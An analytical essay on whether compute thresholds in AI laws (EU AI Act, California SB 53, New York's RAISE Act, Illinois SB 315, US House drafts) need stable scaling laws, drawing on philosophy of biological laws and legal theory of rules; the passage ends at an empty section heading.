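# Whether compute-based AI rules need lawlike scaling or only a revisable proxy

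## Compute thresholds and the question they raise

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an artificial intelligence model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such thresholds, and members of the US Congress have proposed another. These lawmakers worry that a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or could carry out a cyberattack without human supervision. Nobody can observe such dangers before the model exists, so the laws use the amount of arithmetic that went into training the model as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the danger.

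### What training compute measures

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train the model. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with this total but is a measure of speed.

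By a common rule of thumb, training a model that uses all its parameters on every token takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the European threshold of 10^25. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the usual American threshold of 10^26. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the American one in just under four months.

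The laws also specify which operations count. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts integer and floating-point operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Article 51 of the EU AI Act likewise refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A developer therefore cannot stay under either figure just by splitting the work into stages. Neither total includes the computation a finished model uses to answer questions.

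### From compute to risk

Researchers who train the same kind of model at many sizes find that its error falls smoothly as compute grows, and a scaling law is the formula they fit to those results. (Other versions relate error to the size of the model or the amount of data.) Error has a narrow meaning here. It measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next token lie from the text that actually follows. The basic form is a power law:

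L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the error at training compute C. E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A is a constant that depends on the model's design, data and training method. The exponent α determines how quickly the removable part of the error falls as compute grows. Real exponents have to be estimated from experiments and are somewhat uncertain, but take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. With α = 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable part by 21 percent, and halving it takes about a thousand times the compute.

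On this curve, the removable error falls by the same proportion between 10^24 and 10^25 as between 10^25 and 10^26, so the formula gives no reason to set a threshold at one of these figures rather than another. Even if the scaling law held perfectly, a legislature would need some other basis for choosing its threshold.

A compute threshold relies on three links: more compute lowers error, lower error increases capability, and greater capability increases risk. A scaling law in the strict sense covers only the first link, and only for developers who use their compute sensibly, since it is possible to use 10^26 operations to train a bad model. The choice of where to set the threshold therefore has to be based on the later links.

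The link from error to capability is looser. Capability consists of many separate skills, and a small fall in average error over a mass of text may come with a large change in a particular skill or no change at all. Capability also depends on what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways in which it has moved to the stage of use: letting a model reason for longer or try many times, embedding it in software that gives it tools and memory, and compressing large models into small ones that run on ordinary hardware. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The second model would then be a factor of ten below even the European threshold.

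The risk a model poses depends on the world around it as well as on its capabilities. California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from another source. The same capability in the same model could therefore count as a risk in one year but not in a later one, because other people have published similar information in between.

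The EU AI Act connects compute to risk in two steps. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and those capabilities put it in the class "with systemic risk". California's law defines a "frontier model" by its training compute and leaves larger developers to assess what the model can do and how dangerous that is.

### The figures now in law

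The figure of 10^26 first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes that no model on the market had exceeded the threshold when the order was issued, and that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order the month before.

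California adopted the same number in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act initially combined a similar compute figure with a minimum training cost and a provision for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the distillation provision with California's language, which Illinois's SB 315 also matches. All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compared them.

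At the federal level, a compute threshold has only been proposed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which defines a frontier model by the 10^26 figure. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill developed from it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same 10^26 threshold and lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of the bill's clause on state law.

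The chair of the House Energy Committee said in September that the bill would no longer advance, Faisal (2026) reported in late November in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*. The sponsors have since released a revised outline. In describing it, Faisal mentions a revenue cutoff of five billion dollars a year but no compute figure, so it is unclear whether the federal plan still includes 10^26.

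| Instrument | Figure (operations) | Effect of exceeding it | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Duty to report to the federal government | Revoked |
| SB 53, California Legislature | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" | Enacted September 29, 2025 |
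| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 | As in California | Enacted; amended March 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | 10^26 | As in California | Enacted 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, U.S. House of Representatives | 10^26 | Model is a "frontier model" | Discussion draft; successor bill stalled |

The two figures differ by a factor of ten, but the difference in their legal effect probably matters more. In Europe, 10^25 creates only a presumption. A developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can separately place a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European rule therefore allows mistaken classifications to be corrected one model at a time. In California, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it does not qualify, however capable it is.

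California adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also meet heavier duties, such as writing, publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The revenue test spares small firms that cross the compute threshold from these heavier duties, but it doesn't extend the law to dangerous models below the threshold.

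### Two views of what a threshold needs

Critics of these rules hold that a threshold is arbitrary unless the relation between compute and capability is stable. A law that imposes duties at 10^26 operations treats two developers differently because one used more computation, although computation is harmless in itself. This makes sense only if the amount of computation indicates what a model can do, and if it indicates the same thing next year as it did when the legislature passed the law. Otherwise, two equally capable models fall under different rules because of when and how their developers trained them.

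According to Ansari's summary, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the current definitions. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, and distillation reproduces much of a large model's behavior with a fraction of the compute. Maldonado sees harm both in over-inclusion, which imposes audits and paperwork on developers whose models threaten nobody, and in under-inclusion, which leaves dangerous models unregulated.

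Defenders reply that this objection holds a regulation to the standard of a physical law. They think a threshold needs only a trend that holds well enough for a period and a working way to amend the figure afterwards. They can point out that the laws' drafters plainly did not expect the numbers to last. Article 51 tasks the Commission with amending the thresholds when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or better hardware. California's law calls for a yearly review, although the reviewing department can only send recommendations to the legislature. The law's opening findings also state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

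The defense is also practical, because a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins and so know which duties will apply. Capability, by contrast, cannot be tested until the model exists. Among the writers Ansari surveys, Pistillo and colleagues accept thresholds as workable if capability evaluations and monitoring after release accompany them, while Erben and colleagues propose a method for defining, measuring and updating the European threshold. Ansari holds that compute works as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look but not as a complete system of regulation.

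The critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than it seems. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the present definitions but does not call for lawmakers to stop defining frontier models. The commentary recommends a definition based on capabilities, with a process for regular updates, which is half of what the defenders want. The demand for strict stability is also weaker than it seems, because even a perfectly stable scaling law would not establish how compute relates to capability and risk, or which number to choose. The defenders' case depends heavily on a "working way to amend" the threshold, because if nobody uses the power to revise it in time, the law keeps the outdated figure that the critics complain about.

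A fixed compute threshold can also become too high for one purpose and too low for another at the same time. As methods improve, developers need less compute to produce a given dangerous ability, so a threshold meant to catch that ability should come down. As computing gets cheaper, more developers pass the same threshold with models that are no longer near the front, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading few should go up. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Whether this growth is a fault in the rule depends on whether the rule was meant to catch a handful of leaders or every model above a certain level of danger.

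In either case, what a fixed compute figure indicates about a model changes over time, and this drift happens at some rate. Correcting the figure also takes time, and the revision lag is the period between a threshold becoming outdated and a new one taking effect. Suppose the compute needed for some ability halves every year. If a legislature replaces its figure after one year, the old figure is outdated by a factor of two. If it takes five years, the figure is outdated by a factor of 32, which is more than the gap between the European and American thresholds. The trend is equally unstable in both cases, but only the slower legislature has a serious problem. The question for each law and each kind of drift is therefore whether revision is fast enough to keep up.

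## Philosophical accounts of laws that hold only under conditions

The disagreement between critics who want a stable relation between compute and capability and defenders who would settle for a usable trend resembles one that philosophers of biology had in the 1990s. Biologists depend on generalizations that have exceptions and that became true only at some point in the history of life. Philosophers disagreed about whether such generalizations are laws, and in arguing about it they distinguished several ways a regularity can be reliable.

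### The strict conception of a law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the traditional view, on which a law of nature is a true, universal statement about the world that supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. The standard example is Newton's second law, F = ma. Sandra Mitchell's *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000) divides this view into four requirements. A law must have empirical content, so that it isn't true merely by definition. It must also cover all of space and time, have no exceptions, and hold by natural necessity.

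The last requirement excludes accidents. It is true that no naturally occurring ball of gold on Earth is more than 100 meters across, and the same is true of uranium. But a ball of enriched uranium that size would start a chain reaction long before it was complete, whereas a gold ball that size is physically possible and there has just never been enough gold in one place. On the strict conception, only the statement about uranium expresses a law.

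Mendel's law of segregation does badly by this standard. It states that for each pair of genes in a sexual organism, half of the egg or sperm cells carry one member of the pair and half carry the other. John Beatty argued that natural selection produced this even split, so a different history would have produced a different ratio, and future selection could undo the present one. He called this weak contingency. He also described strong contingency, in which the same starting conditions and selection pressures can lead to different outcomes. The law also has exceptions, since some genes end up in more than half of the cells. Beatty concluded that biology has no laws of its own, because a law has to be more than contingently true.

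Robert Brandon and Elliott Sober accepted that contingent generalizations are not laws, according to Mitchell's *Pragmatic Laws* (1997), though they drew different lessons. Brandon held that biological regularities do explain things and do support predictions, but only within a limited range that biologists have to discover case by case, and he was willing to give up the word "law" for them. Sober tried to recover a law by writing the history into the formula:

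I → (if P then Q)

In Sober's view, every contingent rule has a corresponding non-contingent law of the form "if I, then (if P then Q)". Here "if P then Q" is the contingent rule, such as Mendel's, and I stands for all the historical conditions that made it true. The law holds even if those conditions change and the rule fails.

Anyone could rescue a claim about AI in the same way, by saying that more compute gives lower error given the present type of network, present training methods and plentiful text. Mitchell's answer to Sober explains why this gains so little. Fourier's law of heat conduction also depends on a background condition, that the universe is not at one uniform temperature, but this has held since shortly after the Big Bang and is extremely unlikely to change. Mendel's law depends on a complicated mix of selection pressures, mutations and migrations, and a small difference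 among them could have produced a very different result. Both formulas write their conditions as I, which conceals how many there are and how easily they change.

### Mitchell's pragmatic account

Mitchell distinguishes three ways of deciding whether a science has laws. The normative approach starts from a definition and checks each generalization against it, as Beatty, Brandon and Sober did. The paradigmatic approach compares generalizations with accepted examples of laws in physics. Martin Carrier defended biological laws on this basis, pointing out that physical laws also have boundary conditions and restricted domains. Mitchell objects that resemblance to Newton's laws doesn't explain why Newton's laws count as laws, and that the accepted examples differ considerably from one another.

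Mitchell's pragmatic approach starts with how people use laws, which is to predict, explain and intervene successfully. Each of these uses requires applying a relation found in one setting to another, so Mitchell asks how widely, and under what conditions, a generalization can be applied. A universal law without exceptions would apply everywhere, but Mitchell thinks hardly any scientific law is so unrestricted, and places the familiar examples on a continuum according to the stability of the conditions they depend on.

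| Regularity, from most to least stable | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Conservation of mass-energy | Features of the universe that are, as far as anyone knows, extremely stable |
| Conservation of mass | Energies too low to turn matter into energy |
| Second law of thermodynamics | A very large number of molecules |
| Galileo's law of free fall, with its numerical value | The mass of the Earth |
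| No gold sphere is wider than 100 meters | How stars and planets happened to form |
| Mendel's laws | Evolutionary history, and a continuing advantage for the genes involved |
| All the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper | Nobody adding a different coin |

The last entry is a stock example of an accident, named after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The second, conservation of mass, is perhaps the most instructive, because physicists have known for a century that it fails in nuclear reactions and scientists still use it every day. Mitchell argues that a law with exceptions is still useful as long as its users have some understanding of where it applies. The less stable the conditions, the more they need to know about a new case before they can rely on the law. Someone who uses Mendel's law has to know something about the organism, while someone who uses conservation of mass-energy hardly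 needs to know where the evidence for it came from.

Besides stability, generalizations also differ in strength and abstraction. Strength is how tightly one thing determines another. Galileo's law fixes a single outcome, while Mendel's gives a probability. Abstraction is how much detail the generalization leaves out. Mitchell counts 18 possible kinds of water molecule, which differ in their isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen. Someone studying the tides should ignore these differences, but a chemist sometimes can't, because deuterium is about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen and can slow a reaction. The right levels of abstraction and accuracy depend on the problem. A crude relation between a chemical and insect deaths may be enough for killing a pest, whereas raising the fertility of bees may require a detailed account of the mechanism.

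### Objections from Woodward and Lange

Like Mitchell, James Woodward dislikes the all-or-nothing distinction between laws and accidents, but in *Law and Explanation in Biology* (2001) he thinks the property to measure is invariance rather than stability. A relation between X and Y is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

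A regularity can be stable across space without being invariant under intervention, and the reverse is also possible. Every region of space has background radiation of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, a regularity about as stable across space as any can be. Yet if someone heated the radiation in one region, the other regions would stay as they were, because all of them owe their temperature to a common cause in the early universe. The regularity therefore holds under no intervention. By contrast, an unusual kind of spring that pulls back with a force proportional to its extension may exist only in one small corner of the universe, and it breaks if stretched too far. Within the spring's range, however, changing the extension changes the force in proportion. This relation is local and fragile but invariant, and Woodward holds that it explains the spring's behavior while the radiation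 regularity explains nothing.

Woodward therefore proposes a minimum requirement and allows for degrees beyond it. A relation that survives no intervention is not explanatory, and relations that survive some interventions differ in the number and importance of those interventions. Mitchell's continuum has no such minimum. Woodward argues that it "threatens to treat any de facto regularity as a law", even the one about the coins in the pocket, qualified only by saying that some of these laws are not very stable.

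Marc Lange also wants a sharp line between laws and accidents but draws it elsewhere. His *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* (1999) uses the example of a table covered with copper wires to show that laws do not simply hold under a wider range of suppositions than accidents do. If copper had been an insulator, the law that copper conducts electricity would have failed, but the accidental fact that all the wires on the table are copper would still have held.

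Lange instead tests truths in sets. A set of truths, together with everything that follows from them, is stable if all its members would still have held under every supposition that is logically consistent with the whole set. The laws of nature pass this test. A set fails if it includes the accident about the wires but leaves out another accident, that all the pears on a certain tree are ripe. The supposition "either some wire is not copper or some pear is not ripe" is consistent with that set, since an unripe pear would make it true. But nothing guarantees that the exception would have been a pear rather than a wire, so the wires might not all have been copper. Lange argues that every set containing an accident fails in a similar way, apart from the trivial case of the set of all truths.

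For sciences that deal in approximations, Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, relaxes the test twice. The members of the set need only be reliable, meaning close enough to the truth for the purposes at hand. And they have to hold only under suppositions that matter to the field. Lange's example is the area law of island biogeography, according to which the number of species S of some group on an island grows with the island's area A:

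S = c × A^z

The area law's constants, c and z, differ between groups of species and groups of islands. If z were 0.3, an island ten times as large would have about twice as many species. Like a neural scaling law, the area law is a power law whose constants hold only within a family of cases. It has exceptions, since a small island near the mainland may have more species than a large remote one. It might also have failed if the Earth had no magnetic field, because cosmic rays could then have prevented life. Lange considers this second failure irrelevant because biogeographers have no reason to ask about planets without magnetic fields. They do ask what would happen if an island were half the size, so the law has to hold in that case. Lange leaves open whether it does, or whether the number of species depends on so many local influences that islands can only be studied case by case.

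In a later assessment, *Sometimes You Ride the Pegasus, Sometimes You Take the Road*, Anya Plutynski accepts Lange's test in principle but doubts that scientists can apply it. Fields have no fixed borders, researchers borrow from other fields, and they often do not know all the background conditions their generalizations depend on, so she finds Mitchell's refusal to draw a sharp line more defensible. She also observes that federal policy on cigarette advertising relies on the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, and policy on endangered species on the claim that small isolated populations are more likely to die out, though nobody calls either claim a law of nature. Both are well-established causal claims, however, so their use in policy doesn't by itself justify relying on a compute threshold.

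H.K. Andersen's *Every View is a View From Somewhere* defends Mitchell against another rival, the Humean view that the laws are whichever generalizations together most efficiently and accurately describe the entire history of the universe. On that view, a change in some distant galaxy could alter what counts as a law here. Andersen reads Mitchell as working from the bottom up, so that a generalization can be a law if it reaches even a little beyond the cases already observed and comes with information about when to apply it. Andersen adds that the law does not apply outside those conditions, which does not make it false. (Andersen uses "strength" for how contingent a law is, where Mitchell means how tightly it determines an outcome.) This makes room for modest, local laws of the sort a regulator might hope for, but it also lets their defenders excuse any failure by saying that the conditions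 were not met.

### Whether scaling laws can fail

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask whether any evidence could refute claims about scale. They distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is just the power law between training compute and error, with an exponent that early experiments placed between about −0.07 and −0.35. Evidence could refute it, for example if error stopped falling as compute grew. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Its supporters commonly call these abilities emergent, meaning that they arrive suddenly and nobody can predict when. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that a prediction of some unspecified ability at some unspecified size can never turn out wrong.

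They also cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggesting that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all five right rises from about 3 to 59 percent. A graph of fully correct answers therefore shows a leap that a graph of correct digits does not. Schaeffer and colleagues made apparent leaps in arithmetic disappear by switching to a measure that gives partial credit.

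A legislature that sets a compute threshold at 10^26 because it believes dangerous abilities emerge at about that scale is relying on the strong hypothesis, which rules out no outcome. If the leaps are partly a product of scoring, the underlying progress may be more predictable than the word "emergent" implies. All-or-nothing scoring may still be right for some dangers, since an attack that requires five correct steps fails if one is wrong. Even then, a forecaster could track the success rate of each step and estimate when the whole attack will begin to succeed.

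A regulator can also rely on a much weaker claim than the strong hypothesis. It might be enough that, among models released in a given year, nearly all those with a certain dangerous ability used more than a certain amount of compute. This claim does not explain why the ability appears, and a single list of models could refute it.

### Mitchell's dimensions applied to compute

Mitchell, Woodward and Lange wrote about biology and physics, so applying their tests to the claim that more training compute gives more capability goes beyond their papers. Applying them is useful mainly because the claim scores very differently from one dimension to another.

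Galileo's law is the best guide to its stability. The general form of the law, that bodies fall with constant acceleration near the surface, holds on the Moon as well as on Earth. The figure of 9.8 meters per second squared holds only on Earth, because it depends on the planet. The formula for error as a function of compute, L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), has the same two layers. Suppose that a better training method gets k times as much out of every operation. The error is then

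E + A × (kC)^(−α) = E + (A × k^(−α)) × C^(−α)

The exponent is unchanged and only the constant has shrunk. With k = 10, a model trained with 10^25 operations reaches the error that used to take 10^26. The relation is still exactly a power law, but a fixed compute threshold now corresponds to a lower error. Like the figure of 9.8 m/s² for gravitational acceleration near Earth's surface, a compute threshold depends on particular conditions. Critics can therefore be right that the threshold is unstable even if the scaling law is stable, and evidence for the law's stability does little to defend the threshold.

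How stable the form itself is depends on where it comes from, which researchers dispute. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents scaling laws as simple empirical laws that hold "within an architectural family", meaning networks with the same basic design, so a new design could bring new constants. A blog post, *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), argues instead, with some stated uncertainty, that the laws are mainly a property of the data if the design is general enough. In that case, a change in training data would matter more than a change in design. One common version of the data explanation is that networks inherit power-law patterns already present in text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives evidence against this version. It reports that networks trained to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps between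 points on a graph, followed scaling laws even when the data had no power-law structure in its correlations.

This dispute matters in practice because, by Mitchell's reasoning, people who use an unstable regularity need more information about its conditions, and here specialists disagree about what the conditions are. Plutynski's doubt about biology applies at least as strongly here. An official who watches for new network designs may miss a change in data, or the reverse. A later section covers what scaling experiments have found about each.

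The relation is strong, in Mitchell's sense, only at its first link, from compute to error. The links to capability and risk are looser. This problem is separate from instability, because even if training methods never changed again, some models above any threshold would be harmless and some below it would be harmful, and revising the threshold would not fix this.

A count of operations leaves out the quality of the data, the design of the network and the skill of the developer. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu 2026) argues that the compute in a scaling law is best read as "logical compute", an abstract measure of the work done on the model that omits many details of how developers carry it out. For Lu, this abstraction explains why the laws carry over from one technical regime to another. It is a drawback in a legal threshold, because the curves will stay tidy as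 methods improve, and a regulator cannot tell from the count alone that 10^26 operations now produce a more capable model than they used to. An engineer planning a training run may do well to ignore the details, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon has more need of them.

Woodward's invariance matters even for a rule that only sorts models, because a legal threshold gives developers a reason to change the quantity it measures. Sorting requires only a predictor, which need not be a cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. But suppose capability came from talented staff, and companies with talented staff also happened to buy the most chips. Compute would then predict capability, yet such a company could cut its compute to just below the threshold without losing any capability.

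Scaling experiments are good evidence against this possibility. The experimenters set the amount of compute themselves, keep the method fixed, and see the error change, which is very nearly an intervention in Woodward's sense. Compute and error are therefore related more like the extension and force of the spring than like the radiation in two regions of space. But the response is weak. With an exponent of 0.05, a developer who trains with 0.9 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 gets a removable error only about 1 percent higher. A causal relation this weak discourages developers from staying far below a threshold, but hardly discourages them from stopping just short of it.

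Developers can also change their method while reducing compute, for instance by distilling a large model into a small one. This is not an intervention on compute as Woodward defines it, because the new method affects capability by a route that bypasses compute. The relation between compute and capability could hold under every proper intervention, and the threshold would still miss the small model. Invariance therefore can't replace Mitchell's stability here. A threshold needs compute to have a causal effect on capability, so that developers who cut compute to evade it also lose capability. It also needs methods to stay roughly as they were when it was set.

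### Fixing the conditions in advance

The pragmatic standard has a weakness that matters more in law than in biology. If a generalization only has to be useful under some conditions, almost any convenient correlation will qualify if its defenders may name the conditions afterwards. Woodward's remark about de facto regularities is one version of this worry. Earman and Roberts raise another in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999), where they argue that nobody has an acceptable account of how laws hedged with "other things being equal" avoid triviality. As Lange reports their concern, scientists who test a law without first stating its content could quietly change what counts as interference whenever the data contradict the law.

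Lange replies that a hedge has content when people share an understanding of what counts as a disturbing factor and can apply it without first looking at the result. He imagines a runner, Jones, who claims he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. Jones fails and reasonably blames a muddy track. But when he fails again, in good health and on a dry track, and blames the race being on the third Sunday in March, his claim no longer means anything.

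A compute threshold could be protected from counterexamples in the same way. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, an official can reply that the threshold was never meant to cover distilled models. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the official can say that its developer must have trained it badly. Each answer may well be true. Lange's reply works for chemists because they largely agree on what resembles a known exception and have little to gain from stretching the resemblance. Neither is true of AI regulation, where the methods are new and companies, agencies and legislators all have an interest in which exceptions are accepted. A shared understanding is therefore not enough, and the threshold's conditions should be written down before the results come in.

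The claim behind a threshold might be written like this, with invented numbers: "Until the end of 2028, at least nine in ten models that pass a named test of cyberattack ability will have used more than 10^26 operations in training. This will remain true if better methods cut the compute needed for a given error by up to a factor of three. It does not cover distilled models, which have a separate test." Anyone could check this against a list of models. The claim would be false if more than one in ten of the models that pass had used 10^26 operations or fewer, and it would lapse before 2028 ends if methods improved by more than a factor of three. It addresses only under-inclusion, where the threshold misses capable models. A legislature that also cares about burdening harmless models would have to add how many models above the threshold may fail the test before the threshold counts as too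 low.

The existing laws contain parts of such a statement. Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives better algorithms and better hardware as reasons for revision, which amount to a short list of disturbing factors. But it calls for revision "when necessary" without setting a tolerance or a date. Two officials could both read the law correctly and still disagree about whether a tenfold improvement in training methods made revision necessary.

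If a claim states the period for which it holds, the relation between compute and capability can also be much less stable than the strict conception requires. It only has to outlast the revision lag, not last as long as conservation of mass-energy or even Mendel's law. If the lag is 18 months, a claim that holds for three years can support a threshold, but one that holds for only one year can't, however well it fits today's models.

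## What a legal rule asks of a proxy

A compute threshold is a legal rule, and lawyers assume that rules give the wrong result in some cases. Legal theorists have asked why legislatures adopt rules anyway, and their answers help show how many such errors are acceptable in a threshold.

### Why legislatures accept imperfect proxies

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) treats a rule as a generalization with a consequence attached. One of Schauer's examples is a restaurant owner who puts up a "no dogs" sign after a dog has annoyed the customers. The owner wants customers to eat in peace, and the sign mentions dogs because dogs often disturb people. The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would sleep under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screaming parrot. For Schauer, the sign is a rule only if the waiter turns away even the guide dog.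 A waiter who judged each animal by whether it would disturb anyone would be applying the owner's purpose directly, and the sign would make no difference.

A compute threshold misses a dangerous model trained with little compute. One such model doesn't show that the threshold is a bad rule, because every rule misses some cases it should cover. Critics have to show that the threshold's errors are more numerous or more harmful than those of some other way of deciding which models to regulate.

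Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit in advance. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive. A rule usually costs more to write, since someone has to work out the right limit, while a standard costs more to apply, since drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to decide each case. Rules are therefore more economical for conduct that happens often, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied.

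AI models fall on both sides of this line. Developers release many models, but only a few are near the frontier. Kaplow's reasoning would support using a cheap rule to sort the many models and a more expensive, case-by-case judgment for those few near the frontier, which is close to what most defenders of compute thresholds propose.

### A speed limit that drifts

A speed limit shows how a good proxy can go out of date. Speed is harmless in itself, but a faster car takes longer to stop. Its braking distance is

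d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a is how quickly the brakes slow the car. Suppose a legislature wants every car to be able to stop within about 77 meters, and typical brakes take 5 meters per second off the speed every second. The right limit is then 100 kilometers per hour. This limit is over-inclusive for a skilled driver on an empty road and under-inclusive for anyone doing 90 in fog. Many legal systems deal with the fog by adding a standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, which applies below the limit too.

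If brakes improve until they slow a car by 8 meters per second every second, a car at 100 kilometers per hour stops in about 48 meters, and the limit that matches the legislature's purpose rises to about 126 kilometers per hour. The formula still holds, but the limit based on it is out of date. A compute threshold also goes out of date when training methods improve, although the threshold that matches a given level of ability falls rather than rises. A speed limit remains workable because a country's cars change over decades, which leaves the legislature plenty of time to amend it.

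### Filters, presumptions, reports and bans

The errors a threshold can afford also depend on what happens to the models above it. Suppose that a duty costs c when it falls on a harmless model and prevents harm worth b when it falls on a dangerous one. If p is the share of covered models that are dangerous, the duty is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duty to notify the government prevents 49 units of harm for each dangerous model it covers and imposes 1 unit of burden for each safe one. The duty is worthwhile if more than 2 percent of the covered models are dangerous. A ban on training that prevents 100 units of harm for each dangerous model and loses 100 units of benefit for each safe one is worthwhile only above 50 percent. If 60 percent of the models above the compute threshold are dangerous at first, both measures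 make sense. If better defenses against cyberattacks then cut the share to 10 percent, the ban becomes a mistake that should be corrected quickly, while the notification duty is still well worthwhile.

Executive Order 14110 was near the less demanding end of this range. It required developers to report to the government their training plans, their security measures and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a duty to report test results also pushes companies to run the tests, since a company that had run none would look irresponsible.

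A rebuttable presumption, like the one in the EU AI Act, moves the burden of proof to the developer, who knows more about the model than the regulator does. If the presumption is wrong, the developer must pay to rebut it but can then avoid the heavier duties. The presumption still needs to be right most of the time, or rebuttals become a routine expense. This is difficult in the EU because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret this as a standard that changes over time. As the leading models improve, a model trained with just over 10^25 operations falls further behind them, so the presumption is less likely to be true of it.

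None of the enacted laws described so far bans training above a fixed amount of compute, but some writers have proposed such a ban. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues cite two proposals from 2023 to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, at least temporarily. GPT-4, released that March, used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations by the estimate they give, roughly twenty times the proposed limit. Such a ban would have needed compute alone to be a very good indicator of danger for as long as the ban lasted. One of the proposals, however, allowed revising the limit as safety research progressed or as models became smaller.

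When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, crossing it leads only to testing, and the test results determine what else the developer must do. Over-inclusion does fairly little harm here, since a harmless model passes its tests and faces no further requirements. Under-inclusion is more serious, because nobody tests the models that the filter misses. If the threshold catches 60 percent of dangerous models and the tests detect 90 percent of those, the system finds 54 percent of dangerous models, and even perfect tests could not raise this above 60 percent. A filter can therefore tolerate a good deal of drift that brings in harmless models, but much less drift that leaves out dangerous ones.

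### The case for compute as a first filter

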